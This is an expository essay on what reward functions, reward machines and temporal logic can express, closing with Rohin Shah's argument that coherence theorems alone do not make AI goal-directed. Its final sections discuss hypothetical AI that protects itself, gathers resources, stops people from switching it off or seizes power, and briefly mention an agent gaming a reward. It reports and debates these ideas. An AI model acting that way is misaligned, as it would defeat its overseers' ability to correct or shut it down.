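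Keeping the objectives separate can solve problems that a single reward can't. In the cycle, suppose one reward gives 1 for each left, another gives 1 for each right, and a policy must score at least 5 on both. LL scores 10 and 0, and RR scores 0 and 10, so both fail. LR and RL score 5 on each, so they are the only acceptable policies, which is "exclusive or". Subramani and colleagues note that lists of rewards with minimum scores also have limits, which Miura worked out in 2023.

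Markov reward also cannot express some preferences about risk. Suppose a robot can collect a parcel in each of two rounds. It can collect only in the first round, collect only in the second, or toss a coin in each round to decide whether to collect. All three plans collect one parcel on average, but a robot that tosses coins might collect nothing. A cautious designer is indifferent between the first two plans and prefers either of them to the third. With Markov reward, the value of tossing coins is the average of the values of the first two plans, so if those two tie, the third ties with them.

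This designer's preference satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and a utility function in which the second parcel adds less than the first represents it. But the value of a parcel in the second round depends on whether the robot collected one in the first, and the state doesn't record that.

Modal tasks are about what could happen as well as what does. Suppose a designer wants a robot never to be in a room it couldn't leave. In one building, room X opens from the inside and room Y doesn't, and in another building the reverse is true. A robot that enters X and stays there has the same trajectory in both buildings, so a given reward function values it the same in both, and likewise for a robot that stays in Y. The designer's task requires ranking X above Y in the first building and below it in the second, which no single reward function can do.

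The task is easy in either building alone, because the designer can penalise entering the room that locks. The expressivity relation of Subramani and colleagues allows a new reward function for each environment, so under that relation this example doesn't count against Markov reward. It does count if the designer wants to write one goal and use it everywhere. A utility function over trajectories would fail in the same way, since the trajectories are identical.

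### The ranking of seventeen frameworks

Subramani and colleagues compare seventeen frameworks. Some are equally expressive if designers may use any mathematical function, so the seventeen reduce to eleven classes. In the table, a lottery is the probability distribution over trajectories that a policy produces.

| Framework | How it ranks policies | Directly below it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy orderings | The designer specifies the ordering itself | Policy scores, lottery orderings |
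| Policy scores | Any number for each policy | Lottery scores |
| Lottery orderings (three frameworks) | Any ordering of lotteries | Lottery scores |
| Lottery scores (three frameworks) | Any number for each lottery | Trajectory utility, transformed reward, regularised reward |
| Trajectory utility (three frameworks) | The average of any number given to each trajectory | Reward machines, temporal logic, limit-average reward |
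| Transformed reward | Any function of the expected discounted reward | Markov reward |
| Regularised reward | Discounted reward, adjusted for how the policy spreads its choices among actions | Markov reward |
| Reward machines | Discounted reward from an automaton with a limited memory | Markov reward |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a statement about the trajectory is true | None |
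| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | None |
| Markov reward | Expected discounted reward | None |

A framework can express every goal that any framework below it can. If neither of two frameworks is above the other, each can express a goal that the other can't. This is true of every pair among limit-average reward, temporal logic, reward machines, regularised reward and transformed reward, so a designer choosing among these five has no most expressive one to pick.

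Several of the frameworks can express "exclusive or". With transformed reward, the designer can give left a reward of −1 in A and 1 in B, and right a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B. LR then has an expected reward of −10, RL has 10, and LL and RR have 0. If the designer ranks policies by the absolute value of their expected reward, LR and RL tie for first place. Reward machines and temporal logic can also express the task, because they can refer to the previous action. Regularised reward can't, because its adjustment, like the reward itself, applies to each state separately.

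### Why the frameworks come apart

Transformed reward can also express a threshold, which trajectory utility can't. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes, and the designer wants it to take the scenic route with a probability of at least one half but doesn't care how far the probability exceeds that. Always taking the scenic route is then as good as tossing a coin, and both are better than never taking it. If each trajectory has a utility and the agent is judged by the average, the coin toss has a utility halfway between those of the two routes. It can equal the utility of always taking the scenic route only if both routes have the same utility, but then never taking the scenic route is just as good.

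The threshold breaks the independence axiom, as the limit on average risk in the previous section did. Regularised reward can break it in another way. A designer can use it to express "I don't mind which route you take, but don't choose at random", which ranks a coin toss between two routes below both of them. Expected reward alone can't produce this ranking, because it values the coin toss at the average of the two routes' values, which can't be lower than both.

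Other separations come from continuity, as in the earlier case of an agent that can stay where it is or leave for good. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays and 0 otherwise. The long-run average is 1 for an agent that never leaves and 0 for an agent with even a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted values are 10 and about 9.91. Temporal logic distinguishes the two agents as sharply as the long-run average does, because "the agent never leaves" has probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Reward machines discount their rewards, so their values are also continuous, and their memory doesn't change that.

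Whether this is a defect of discounting depends on the task. If leaving means a reactor melts down, a designer may well want to rank all policies that eventually allow it as equally bad. But someone choosing between two imperfect reactors would want to know which will last longer, and the discounted values contain that information.

Limit-average reward has the opposite weakness of ignoring early steps, so an agent that makes a million mistakes and then behaves perfectly forever scores the same as one that never makes any. Temporal logic can distinguish them with the statement "the agent never makes a mistake", but it handles matters of degree poorly because a statement is either true or false of a trajectory. So if neither the environment nor the policies are random, temporal logic can sort policies into two groups but can't rank three of them in order.

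Near the top of the ranking, frameworks that give each policy a number can't express some goals because there aren't enough numbers. Suppose an agent makes two choices. It picks the safe option with probability p and then the fast option with probability q. The designer ranks policies by p and uses q only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering, after the way dictionaries order words by the first letter and then by the second. Lottery orderings can express it, but no assignment of numbers to policies can.

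To see why, suppose such numbers existed. For any p, the policies run from q = 0 to q = 1, so their scores cover a range. The ranges for different values of p can't overlap, since every policy with a higher p must beat every policy with a lower one. Each range contains at least one fraction, so every p would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so this is impossible.

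This argument needs infinitely many policies and perfect precision. If p is only known to three decimal places, the score 2000p + q works, because the smallest possible difference in p is then worth 2 points and q is never worth more than 1. Of all the separations here, this one probably matters least in practice. (Lottery orderings have a gap as well. They can't distinguish policies that differ only in states the agent never visits, whereas policy scores can.)

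### The cost of being more expressive

Policy orderings are the most expressive framework, but only because the designer ranks the policies directly. Just below them are policy scores and lottery orderings. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the frameworks at the top is tractable to optimise in general, but they leave a proper study to future work. Some of the reasons appear in their proofs. To make a list of rewards as expressive as lottery scores, they use a separate reward function for every possible transition, which would mean 40,000 functions for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions.

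There is also a reason to expect a trade-off lower down, since a framework that can express two separate peaks in the score can also leave an agent stuck on the lower one. Markov reward is easy to optimise because an agent can improve its policy one state at a time and be sure of reaching the best one. The same property prevents Markov reward from expressing "exclusive or". Suppose the transformed reward for that task gives 0.8 instead of 1 for left in B. LR still scores 10, but RL now scores 9, LL scores 1 and RR scores 0. An agent that has learned RL can't improve by changing its choice in one state, so it may never discover LR.

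Subramani and colleagues raise a doubt about the value of frameworks more expressive than trajectory utility. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ordering of lotteries that trajectory utility can't express must violate continuity or independence. People who regard these axioms as requirements of rationality can therefore accept every proof and still hold that trajectory utility expresses every rational goal. They will find it harder to dismiss the gap between trajectory utility and Markov reward, because Markov reward can't express the road task or the cautious parcel collector's goal, even though both satisfy the original four axioms.

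The gap matters for reward learning, in which a program infers a reward function from human judgements instead of using one written by a designer. Subramani and colleagues point out that many such methods learn a number for each transition, as in an experiment that trained a simulated robot to do backflips. If people judge the robot by a standard that no Markov reward can express, collecting more judgements won't make the learned reward match that standard.

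### Reward as a language for goals

Abel and Ho treat expressivity as one of several properties of a goal language. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, what it means. An active sentence and its passive version differ in form but describe the same event. On this view, rewards are syntax, and a reward function's meaning is the preference over policies that results once we specify how rewards combine into values and how values rank policies.

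Reward functions with quite different numbers can express the same goal. A classic result on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for progress, gives a form for the extra rewards that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours adds a small reward for each day's improvement. If slower days carry no penalty, the best plan is to slow down and speed up repeatedly, so the extra reward has changed the goal. To keep the original goal, the runner must also add a penalty for getting slower.

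Some of Abel and Ho's claims about expressivity are too strong. They restate the 2021 theorem as though every finite environment had an acceptable set that Markov reward can't express. But an environment with one state and two actions has only three possible non-empty acceptable sets, and Markov reward can express them all. They also list average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, although Subramani and colleagues proved that each can express something the other can't.

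Their broader point doesn't depend on these details. Much of the history of reward has little to do with what it can express. Markov reward suits dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. Many planning and learning algorithms rely on this calculation. Abel and Ho list lexicographic rewards as more expressive but not suited to dynamic programming. Distributional methods, which track the whole range of possible total rewards instead of only the average, can represent the same preferences as ordinary reward and still help an agent generalise.

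Goal languages also differ in how easily one can combine goals. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat knows the best route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best route for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both of the small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

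## Goals written as automata and in temporal logic

Combining goals is easier in a language that has words for it. "Go to a button, then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue area" joins simple goals with "then", "and" and "never", and both automata and temporal logic can state it almost directly. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) uses this task as an example for a simulated robot. A robot that has only learned a route to each kind of object can fail in the same way as the rat that averaged its two routes, because its usual route to the button may run through a blue area.

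Their robot instead learns, for each kind of object, how good every action is for reaching every possible combination of objects. It can then combine these values before it chooses a route, taking the lower of two values for "and" and the higher for "or". With three kinds of object, there are 256 conditions the robot might have to meet, and it doesn't need to learn a separate skill for each. The robot is guaranteed to complete the task if the task is possible, though not necessarily by the best route.

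### Running a reward machine

Whether the cylinder counts yet depends on whether the robot has been to the button, and a reward machine keeps track of this. A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a finite automaton that reads the agent's steps and outputs rewards. It has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state. One rule gives the next internal state, based on the current one and the agent's latest step, and another gives the reward. The rewards then add up with a discount as usual.

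A machine with three internal states can express "exclusive or" in the two-state cycle, which Markov reward cannot. It records the choice in A and gives reward in B only if the choice there is different.

| Environment | Machine before | Choice | Reward | Machine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | left | 0 | "left" |
| A | blank | right | 0 | "right" |
| B | "left" | left | 0 | blank |
| B | "left" | right | 1 | blank |
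| B | "right" | left | 1 | blank |
| B | "right" | right | 0 | blank |
| B | blank | either | 0 | blank |

Suppose the agent follows LR and starts in A. It goes left, gets nothing, and the machine moves to "left". In B it goes right, gets 1, and the machine returns to blank. This repeats forever, so the agent gets 1 every second step. An agent that follows LL also puts the machine in "left", but then goes left in B and gets nothing. The last row covers an agent that starts in B, where there is no earlier choice to compare with.

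With a discount factor of 0.9, LR and RL are each worth 4.5, and LL and RR are worth 0. Swapping the rewards in the four rows where the machine has recorded a choice is enough to express the road task, in which the agent must stay on one side. A similar machine that records last night's dish can express the wish for a different dinner each night.

Subramani and colleagues use a slightly different machine for "exclusive or". It records the latest choice in either state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next choice differs, which makes LR and RL worth 9. Both machines rank the four policies the same way.

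### Pairing the environment with the machine

The reward in B depends on a fact that the environment's state leaves out, so it is not Markov. The product construction fixes this by combining the environment's state and the machine's state into a single state. In the cycle this gives four pairs: (A, blank), (B, blank), (B, "left") and (B, "right"). The next pair and the reward now depend only on the current pair and the action, so the reward function is an ordinary Markov one. The reward is 1 for going right in (B, "left") or left in (B, "right"), and 0 otherwise.

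This is consistent with the proof that no Markov reward expresses the task, because that proof concerns a world with two states. On the pairs, an agent can follow the rule of doing in B the opposite of what it did in A, which none of the four original policies contains. It can also reach this rule gradually. An agent that always goes left can start earning rewards by changing only its choice in (B, "left"), whereas in the original cycle LL and LR differ in everything the agent does in B.

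Standard learning algorithms therefore work on the product. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use the product to prove that their version of Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. The algorithm also learns more from each step, using a technique from earlier work on reward machines. If the agent goes right in B after going left in A, the algorithm records the reward of 1, works out that the same move would have earned 0 after going right in A, and learns from both.

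The drawback is a larger state space. In one of Krug and Neider's tasks, a robot in an office of 165 squares must visit one room, then another, then return to its starting point. The machine needs four internal states, one for each number of errands completed, from zero to three, so the product has up to 660 states. That is manageable, but each independent yes-or-no fact the machine has to track doubles the number of internal states, so 20 such facts require more than a million.

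Markov reward can express anything a reward machine can once the state includes the machine's internal state. Part of the difference in what the two can express therefore comes from what the state description contains.

A finite-state reward machine cannot express some goals, however many states it has. To reward the agent whenever it has gone left exactly as often as right, the machine must keep a count that can grow without limit. And because a reward machine discounts future rewards, no amount of memory lets it put "never leave" first and rank all policies that eventually leave equally.

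### Where the state description comes from

The designer has to decide what the machine can read. In the definition that Subramani and colleagues use, it reads the environment's states and the agent's actions directly, so a machine with one internal state is a Markov reward function. In many applications, the machine reads only labels that a programmer has attached to certain states, such as "at the coffee machine". Krug and Neider point out that such a machine may be unable to express even a Markov task. For example, no such machine can reward one particular square if that square has no label of its own.

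Their symbolic reward machines replace the labels with conditions on the state itself, such as inequalities between coordinates. A program can also learn the machine from experience. It starts with a machine with one internal state and compares the rewards that machine predicts with those the agent receives. When the two disagree, the program stores that run as a counterexample and builds a new machine that fits every counterexample so far. In their experiments, this method performs as well as earlier ones that rely on hand-made labels.

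In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) go further and question whether to take the state as given. They argue that building a useful state is part of intelligent behaviour. Expert Tetris players rotate a falling piece on the screen instead of in their heads. In a well-known philosophical example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes a museum's address in a notebook he always carries, and relies on it as other visitors rely on memory. The players and the man both change their surroundings so that what they can see is enough to act on.

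An agent in the cycle could do the same with a piece of chalk, by writing its choice in A on a wall that it can see from B. It would then have built the product for itself. (A designer would be unwise to base the reward on the chalk mark, since the agent could earn it by writing down the wrong choice.)

Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that maximising reward is not enough when the state is not Markov. They grant that the full history is always a Markov state, and that taking notes may well lead to more reward. But they object that the reward comes much later than the note, so standard algorithms have trouble connecting the two, and that increasing reward is in any case not what drives note-taking. They propose a second drive towards "coherence", a good fit between agent and surroundings, which they represent with complex numbers.

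The first half of this argument is persuasive as a point about learning, but it doesn't show that reward can't express the goal, since a reward function can rank the policy that takes notes above the one that doesn't. It is hard to judge whether coherence would help, because the proposal includes no algorithm or experiment.

### Temporal logic

A reward machine says how to pay the agent. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, says what should happen and leaves the payment open. Its formulas start from simple statements about a single step, such as "the robot is charging", and combine them with "and", "or", "not" and operators about time. "Next p" means that p is true at the following step. "p until q" means that q is true sooner or later and p is true at every step before that. "Eventually" and "always" can be defined from these. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies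 with Guarantees*, gives examples of increasing complexity, which look like this for a robot:

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| (not moving) until charged | The robot stays put until it is charged, and it does get charged |
| always indoors | The robot never goes outside |
| eventually always docked | From some point on, the robot stays docked for good |
| (eventually always docked) and (always not on the stairs) | As above, and the robot is never on the stairs |

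A formula is either true or false of a whole trajectory, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true of the trajectory it produces. "Exclusive or" can be written as "always: if left, then next right, and if right, then next left", which gives LR and RL a score of 1 and LL and RR a score of 0.

Because the formula includes "always", an agent that goes left in A and picks right in B 99% of the time scores 0, the same as LL, since it will eventually slip up. Subramani and colleagues print the formula without "always", so their version checks only the first two choices. The four deterministic policies score the same under both versions, but the agent that slips up 1% of the time scores 0.99 under theirs.

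Automata can also define goals for infinite trajectories. A Büchi automaton has some internal states marked as accepting, and it accepts a trajectory if it can read the entire trajectory while passing through an accepting state infinitely often. The goals that such automata can define are the omega-regular objectives, which include every goal that LTL can express and some that it can't.

Suppose a pump must run every other day, starting today, and is free to run or not on the days in between. An automaton can check this rule by tracking only whether today is a required day and whether the pump has ever missed one. Pierre Wolper proved in 1983 that no LTL formula expresses the rule. For example, "the pump runs today, and whenever it runs, it runs again two days later" is too strong, because a pump that ran on one free day would then have to run on every later free day.

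Other attempts fail because LTL can't count. Suppose a pump runs every day except one. "Always", "eventually" and "until" don't distinguish odd days from even ones, and each "next" reaches only one day further ahead. A formula with ten "next" operators therefore has the same truth value whether the pump ran for 11 or 12 days before the day it missed, even though the missed day was optional in the first case and required in the second.

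How the rule is written also depends on the state description. If the state includes whether the day is required, the rule is simply "always, if the day is required, the pump runs".

### Why two comparisons disagree

According to Shao, reward machines are less expressive than LTL. According to Subramani and colleagues, each can express something the other can't. The claims are based on different comparisons, although they seem to conflict.

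Shao asks which sets of trajectories each framework can specify. On this view, a reward machine works like a regular expression, a search pattern for text, because it must recognise success after a finite number of steps. But no finite number of steps can establish that a robot will keep returning to its charger forever. A reward of 1 for each visit doesn't capture this goal either. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that spends its first ten steps at the charger and never returns gets a total discounted reward of about 6.5, while a robot that meets the goal by visiting every tenth step forever, starting with the first, gets only about 1.5.

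Subramani and colleagues ask which orderings of policies each framework can produce. As noted earlier, LTL can't rank three policies from best to worst if nothing is random, whereas a reward machine can do so by giving rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for three different actions. But LTL can express the ordering with "never leave" at the top, which reward machines can't.

LTL can define goals about the infinite future that reward machines can't, but it can't express degrees of success as reward machines do. Shao's claim is a little too strong even for sets of trajectories. It holds for omega-regular objectives, but a reward machine can impose a penalty the first time the pump misses a required day, and LTL can't state that rule.

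Replacing true and false with a score from 0 to 1 lets the logic express degrees of success. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, do this for finite trajectories. "Not" turns a score of x into 1 − x, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "eventually" takes the highest score over time and "always" takes the lowest. If closeness to the charger is the score, a robot whose closest approach scores 0.8 gets 0.8 for "eventually at the charger" instead of 0. In their experiments, agents trained with these scores completed at least as much of the task as agents trained with true-or-false formulas, and in some environments they did better and learned faster.

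To calculate these scores, the automaton has to store numbers, such as the highest score so far. Adalat and Belardinelli pair the environment's state with the automaton's state and say that a Markov policy is then sufficient. But their definition of the pair leaves out the stored numbers, which the reward depends on. For the reward to be Markov, the state has to include these numbers, which can make the product much larger.

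### Which logical goals an agent can learn

LTL can describe the infinite future, but this limits what can be guaranteed about learning. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin asked when an agent in an unknown environment can be confident, after a limited number of steps, that its policy is close to the best one. The limit may depend on the number of states and actions and on how close and how confident the agent must be, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They proved that this is possible if and only if the formula's truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "Open the door within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually open the door" and "never fall" don't.

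A simple case shows where the difficulty comes from. A room has a closed door and two buttons. Each press of one button has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening the door, and each press of the other has the same chance of jamming it permanently. The agent doesn't know which is which. If the goal is for the door to open eventually, the agent is certain to succeed if it always presses the right button and certain to fail if it always presses the wrong one. But after a million presses it has almost certainly seen nothing happen and can only guess which button is right. More practice doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any number of presses there is a room where the chances are too small for that many to help.

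If the door has to open within 100 presses, the choice of button hardly matters, because even the right one will almost certainly fail. Discounting has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for opening the door, the right button is worth only about a hundred-millionth more than the wrong one, so an agent that guesses wrong is still very close to optimal. Discounted reward is easier to learn partly because it gives almost no weight to the distant events that make the LTL goal hard.

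The theorem does not rule out weaker guarantees. An agent may be guaranteed to find the best policy if it learns forever, or a guarantee may depend on the agent knowing in advance that no possible outcome in its environment has a probability below, say, one in a thousand. But a cleverer way to turn the formula into rewards cannot remove the limit, because the limit applies to the goal however one writes it.

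Many researchers have nevertheless tried to translate LTL into discounted reward, because so many algorithms exist for discounted reward. The usual method is to turn the formula into an automaton, form its product with the environment, and reward the agent for reaching accepting states. Shao's review describes an early version from 2014 that used a simple discounted reward. In 2019, other researchers proved that the policy that earns the most reward under this scheme is not always the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

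However, discounting can favour a fast, risky route over a slow, certain one. Suppose the goal is "eventually reach the exit". A shortcut gets there at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a trap, while a safe route always gets there but takes longer. LTL ranks the safe route first however long it is. With a reward of 1 at the exit and a discount factor of 0.99, the safe route scores higher only if it takes at most 10 extra steps. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 extends this limit to 105 steps, but any discount factor below 1 leaves some limit. Designers who know the environment can choose a high enough discount factor. Otherwise they have to make assumptions, as a later method in Shao's review does.

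Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that actions have no random effects, so there is no shortcut that works only 90% of the time. They also restrict themselves to formulas that a reward machine can handle. Another option is to give up discounting. Shao reports a 2024 result that translates LTL into limit-average reward using a reward machine. This fits the ranking of frameworks, because the machine supplies the memory, and the long-run average, unlike a discounted sum, can separate "never leave" from "almost never leave".

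### Recovering a machine from behaviour

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) try to recover a reward machine from an agent's behaviour, whereas in the work above the designer already knows the goal and looks for a way to state it. The observer sees neither the rewards nor the machine's internal state, but knows how likely the agent is to take each action in each environment state after each sequence of labels. If the agent acts differently in the same environment state after two different sequences, the machine must be in different internal states. The algorithm collects all such pairs of sequences and searches for the smallest machine that ends in different internal states after the two sequences in each pair.

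The two machines for "exclusive or" show why it helps to know how the agent responds to its history. They rank LL, LR, RL and RR identically, so that ranking can't distinguish them. But an agent that can see the machine's internal state behaves differently under each. The machine that gives reward only in B makes both choices in A equally good, since the agent can always choose the opposite in B. The machine that gives reward for every change gives the agent a reason to choose in A the opposite of what it last chose in B.

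Even knowing the policy completely doesn't identify a single machine, because adding the same amount to every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. Shehab and colleagues therefore aim only for a machine that would produce the same behaviour in the environment where they observed the agent. They prove that a record of finite length is enough if the observer knows a limit on the machine's size and the agent is optimal for some reward machine, in a sense that includes a bonus for varying its actions. Without the size limit, no finite record would be enough, because the machine could always start rewarding something else one step after the record ends.

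## The case that any behaviour can be described as maximising something

An observer who tries to recover a reward machine needs a limit on its size, because otherwise too many machines fit. Utility functions over histories leave even more freedom, since one of them fits any agent at all. In 2018 Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, used this fact against a common argument about AI. (Rohin Shah is an AI safety researcher, and the post is on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place.)

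The argument is close to Bales's later argument that competent AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. In this version, the reason is that an AI much smarter than people could notice any self-defeating pattern in its choices that people could notice, and would fix it if that was worth the trouble. Many people think that expected utility maximisers are dangerous, and so conclude that the AI would be dangerous.

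Shah objects to the last step. He separates two reasons for expecting AI systems to be goal-directed, which means steering towards some outcomes across varied circumstances. One is that intelligence alone implies it, and the other is that people are likely to build such systems. Shah argues only against the first.

### A utility function for any policy

Take any deterministic policy, however strange, and define a utility for taking action a after history h:

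U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent collects this utility at every step. With ten steps left, an agent that follows the policy collects 10, and one that departs from it three times collects 7. No action is worth more than 1, so an agent can't make up later for a departure now. If the steps go on forever with a discount factor of 0.9, following the policy is worth 10, which is again the maximum.

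Following the policy is optimal after every history, including those the policy would never have produced. U depends on what the policy would do from that point on, whatever happened before, so an agent that has departed from the policy does best by returning to it.

This doesn't contradict the proofs that Markov reward can't express certain tasks. "Exclusive or" requires two policies to tie for best, ahead of two others, whereas U only has to rank one policy first. U can also depend on the whole history, so it fits policies that depend on memory.

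The construction needs a small repair if the agent's own actions can end the run. Suppose a robot's policy is to work for two days and switch itself off on the third, but to tidy shelves every day from then on if it is still running. Following the policy scores 3. A robot that doesn't switch itself off scores 0 on the third day but 1 for each later day of tidying, so its total reaches 4 by the end of the fifth day. U is therefore higher for disobeying the policy it was built from. One fix is to give 0 for each action that follows the policy and −1 for each departure. Following the policy then always scores 0, and every alternative scores less.

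Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, used a similar construction to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that a suitable reward function exists in principle. They let H be the set of histories in which an AI system behaves as its user intends and avoids a list of known safety problems. If the agent receives reward every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H, the best policy will stay in H, assuming that some policy can. They acknowledge that this settles little in practice, because a program would still have to learn the reward function from a reasonable amount of human feedback and apply it correctly to new cases. The whole difficulty is in specifying H, since a designer who could write it down would already know what the system should do in every situation.

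They use the construction to show that a designer can state a goal, while Shah uses it to show that describing an agent as having a goal means little.

### The twitching robot

Shah's main example is a robot that twitches at random. Its motors are wired to a random number generator, and it has no sensors and doesn't calculate utilities. Most such generators are programs that turn a starting number into a fixed sequence, so the robot might twitch left, left, right, left and so on. It perfectly maximises a utility function U that gives 1 for a left twitch at the first step, 1 for a left twitch at the second, 1 for a right twitch at the third and so on, and 0 for anything else. If the robot breaks down at step 500, one can say that U gave 1 to breaking down at exactly that step.

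If the twitches are truly random, the policy doesn't specify a single action, so U as defined above doesn't apply. A utility function that gives every action the same value still fits, because then everything the robot might do is optimal. This fit is weaker because a coin toss never has higher expected utility than both of its results, so a random policy can tie for best but can't be the only best policy.

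Both are trivial representations, which fit any behaviour either because they reward exactly what the agent does or because they assign everything the same value. They also can't predict anything. To work out which action maximises U at step 501, one must first find out what the robot would do at that step.

A second robot wants to twitch as many times as possible, so it has a reason to protect itself from damage, secure a supply of electricity, and perhaps stop people from switching it off. Shah agrees that a superintelligent robot of this kind would be a threat. The random robot would take none of these precautions. Yet both robots maximise some utility function, and they might look the same for the first few months. Nobody can exploit the random robot by leading it into a series of bad trades, because it has no preferences that the trades could work against.

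One might object that the argument was about intelligent machines, and the random robot isn't intelligent. Shah replies with a system that predicts the world very accurately, including the results of each possible action, but ignores these predictions when choosing how to act. It seems intelligent in at least one sense, and it isn't pursuing anything. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a system, but says that anyone who makes this point is now arguing from facts about what people build rather than from the theorem.

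### What Shah concludes

Shah concludes that the coherence theorems alone do not imply that a superintelligent AI will be goal-directed or dangerous. Every agent maximises the expected value of some utility function, but some agents aren't goal-directed, so one can't infer that an agent is goal-directed from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

Several familiar worries about expected utility maximisers depend on the extra premise that the maximisers have goals. For example, Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems will protect themselves and gather resources begins by assuming systems with goals. The worry that even a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe is plausible if the mistake concerns something like whether people care that their experiences are real. But if a utility function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, and someone wrongly gives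 a 1 to a history in which a person needlessly stubs a toe, the worst that mistake can lead to is a stubbed toe.

Shah later added another argument for this point. If AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a world without chance, where it could predict everything perfectly. But two of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, independence and continuity, are irrelevant in such a world because there are no gambles to compare. The other two require only that the AI can rank outcomes without cycles. It would be very surprising if that were enough to show that the AI will seize power.

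The theorem provides a short description of an agent's choices. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs, so a list of which outcome the agent would choose from each pair has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. Including gambles makes the number of options infinite, but the theorem shows that ten numbers are still enough to describe the agent's choices. It doesn't restrict what those numbers are, and the danger from an AI would depend on them.

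Shah makes an exception for an AI that contains an explicit utility function and calculates with it. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, and Shah expects simple functions to lead to goal-directed behaviour most of the time. (Whether simplicity can separate real goals from invented ones in general is a harder matter.)

Some readers took the post to deny that AI is risky. A year later Shah explained that the post limits which arguments for the risk are valid. The arguments may well be right, but they rest on intuitions about what AI systems will be like, and no theorem proves them. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems. Shah also accepts that Yudkowsky may never have meant to derive goals from the theorems alone, but thinks many readers got that impression.

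Read this way, the argument is sound but narrower than its title suggests. It is compatible with a theorem that makes stronger assumptions, such as John Wentworth's about agents that care about outcomes. It is also compatible with Grace's view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that pressure towards coherence still makes goals more likely.

### The Allais choices

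Decision theorists met the same problem long before anyone applied their theorems to AI. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles. Suppose one ticket will be drawn from a lottery of 100.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| 2 | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| 3 | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
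| 4 | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because they would rather be certain of a fortune than take even a small risk of missing it. Many of the same people prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences. Set the utility of winning nothing to 0. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 means that

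u(£1m) > 0.10u(£5m) + 0.89u(£1m), so 0.11u(£1m) > 0.10u(£5m)

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 means that

0.10u(£5m) > 0.11u(£1m)

These preferences contradict each other. In the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and they pay the same in gambles 3 and 4. With the last column covered, the first choice is identical to the second, so the independence axiom requires people to treat the two choices alike.

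But someone who chooses gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has a particular reason to be upset. They have won nothing when they could have had a sure million. Someone who draws ticket 1 in gamble 4 has also won nothing, but would probably have won nothing anyway. Suppose we count these as two different outcomes, and assign the following utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| £5 million | 1 |
| £1 million | 0.9 |
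| Nothing | 0 |
| Nothing, when I could have had a sure million | −0.5 |

Gamble 1 is now worth 0.9. Gamble 2 is worth 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.896, so gamble 1 is better. Gamble 3 is worth 0.099 and gamble 4 is worth 0.1, so gamble 4 is better. The contradiction has disappeared, and the person is maximising expected utility.

Splitting the outcome in this way would have worked for anyone, because the theory then rules out no pattern of choices. With money as the outcome, expected utility rules out two of the four possible patterns, the common one and its reverse (choosing gambles 2 and 3). Splitting the outcome accommodates the reverse as well. Suppose £1 million is worth 0.95, and "nothing, when I could have had a sure million" is worth 0.5, perhaps because it makes a good story. Gamble 2 then beats gamble 1 by 0.9505 to 0.95, and gamble 3 beats gamble 4 by 0.1045 to 0.1.

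### When two outcomes are different

We can describe any pattern of choice as maximising something if we divide outcomes finely enough. Someone who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the pizza topping they started with looks irrational if the outcomes are toppings. But if the outcomes are whole histories, they may just like histories with a lot of swapping. Shah's U divides outcomes as finely as possible by treating every history as a separate outcome.

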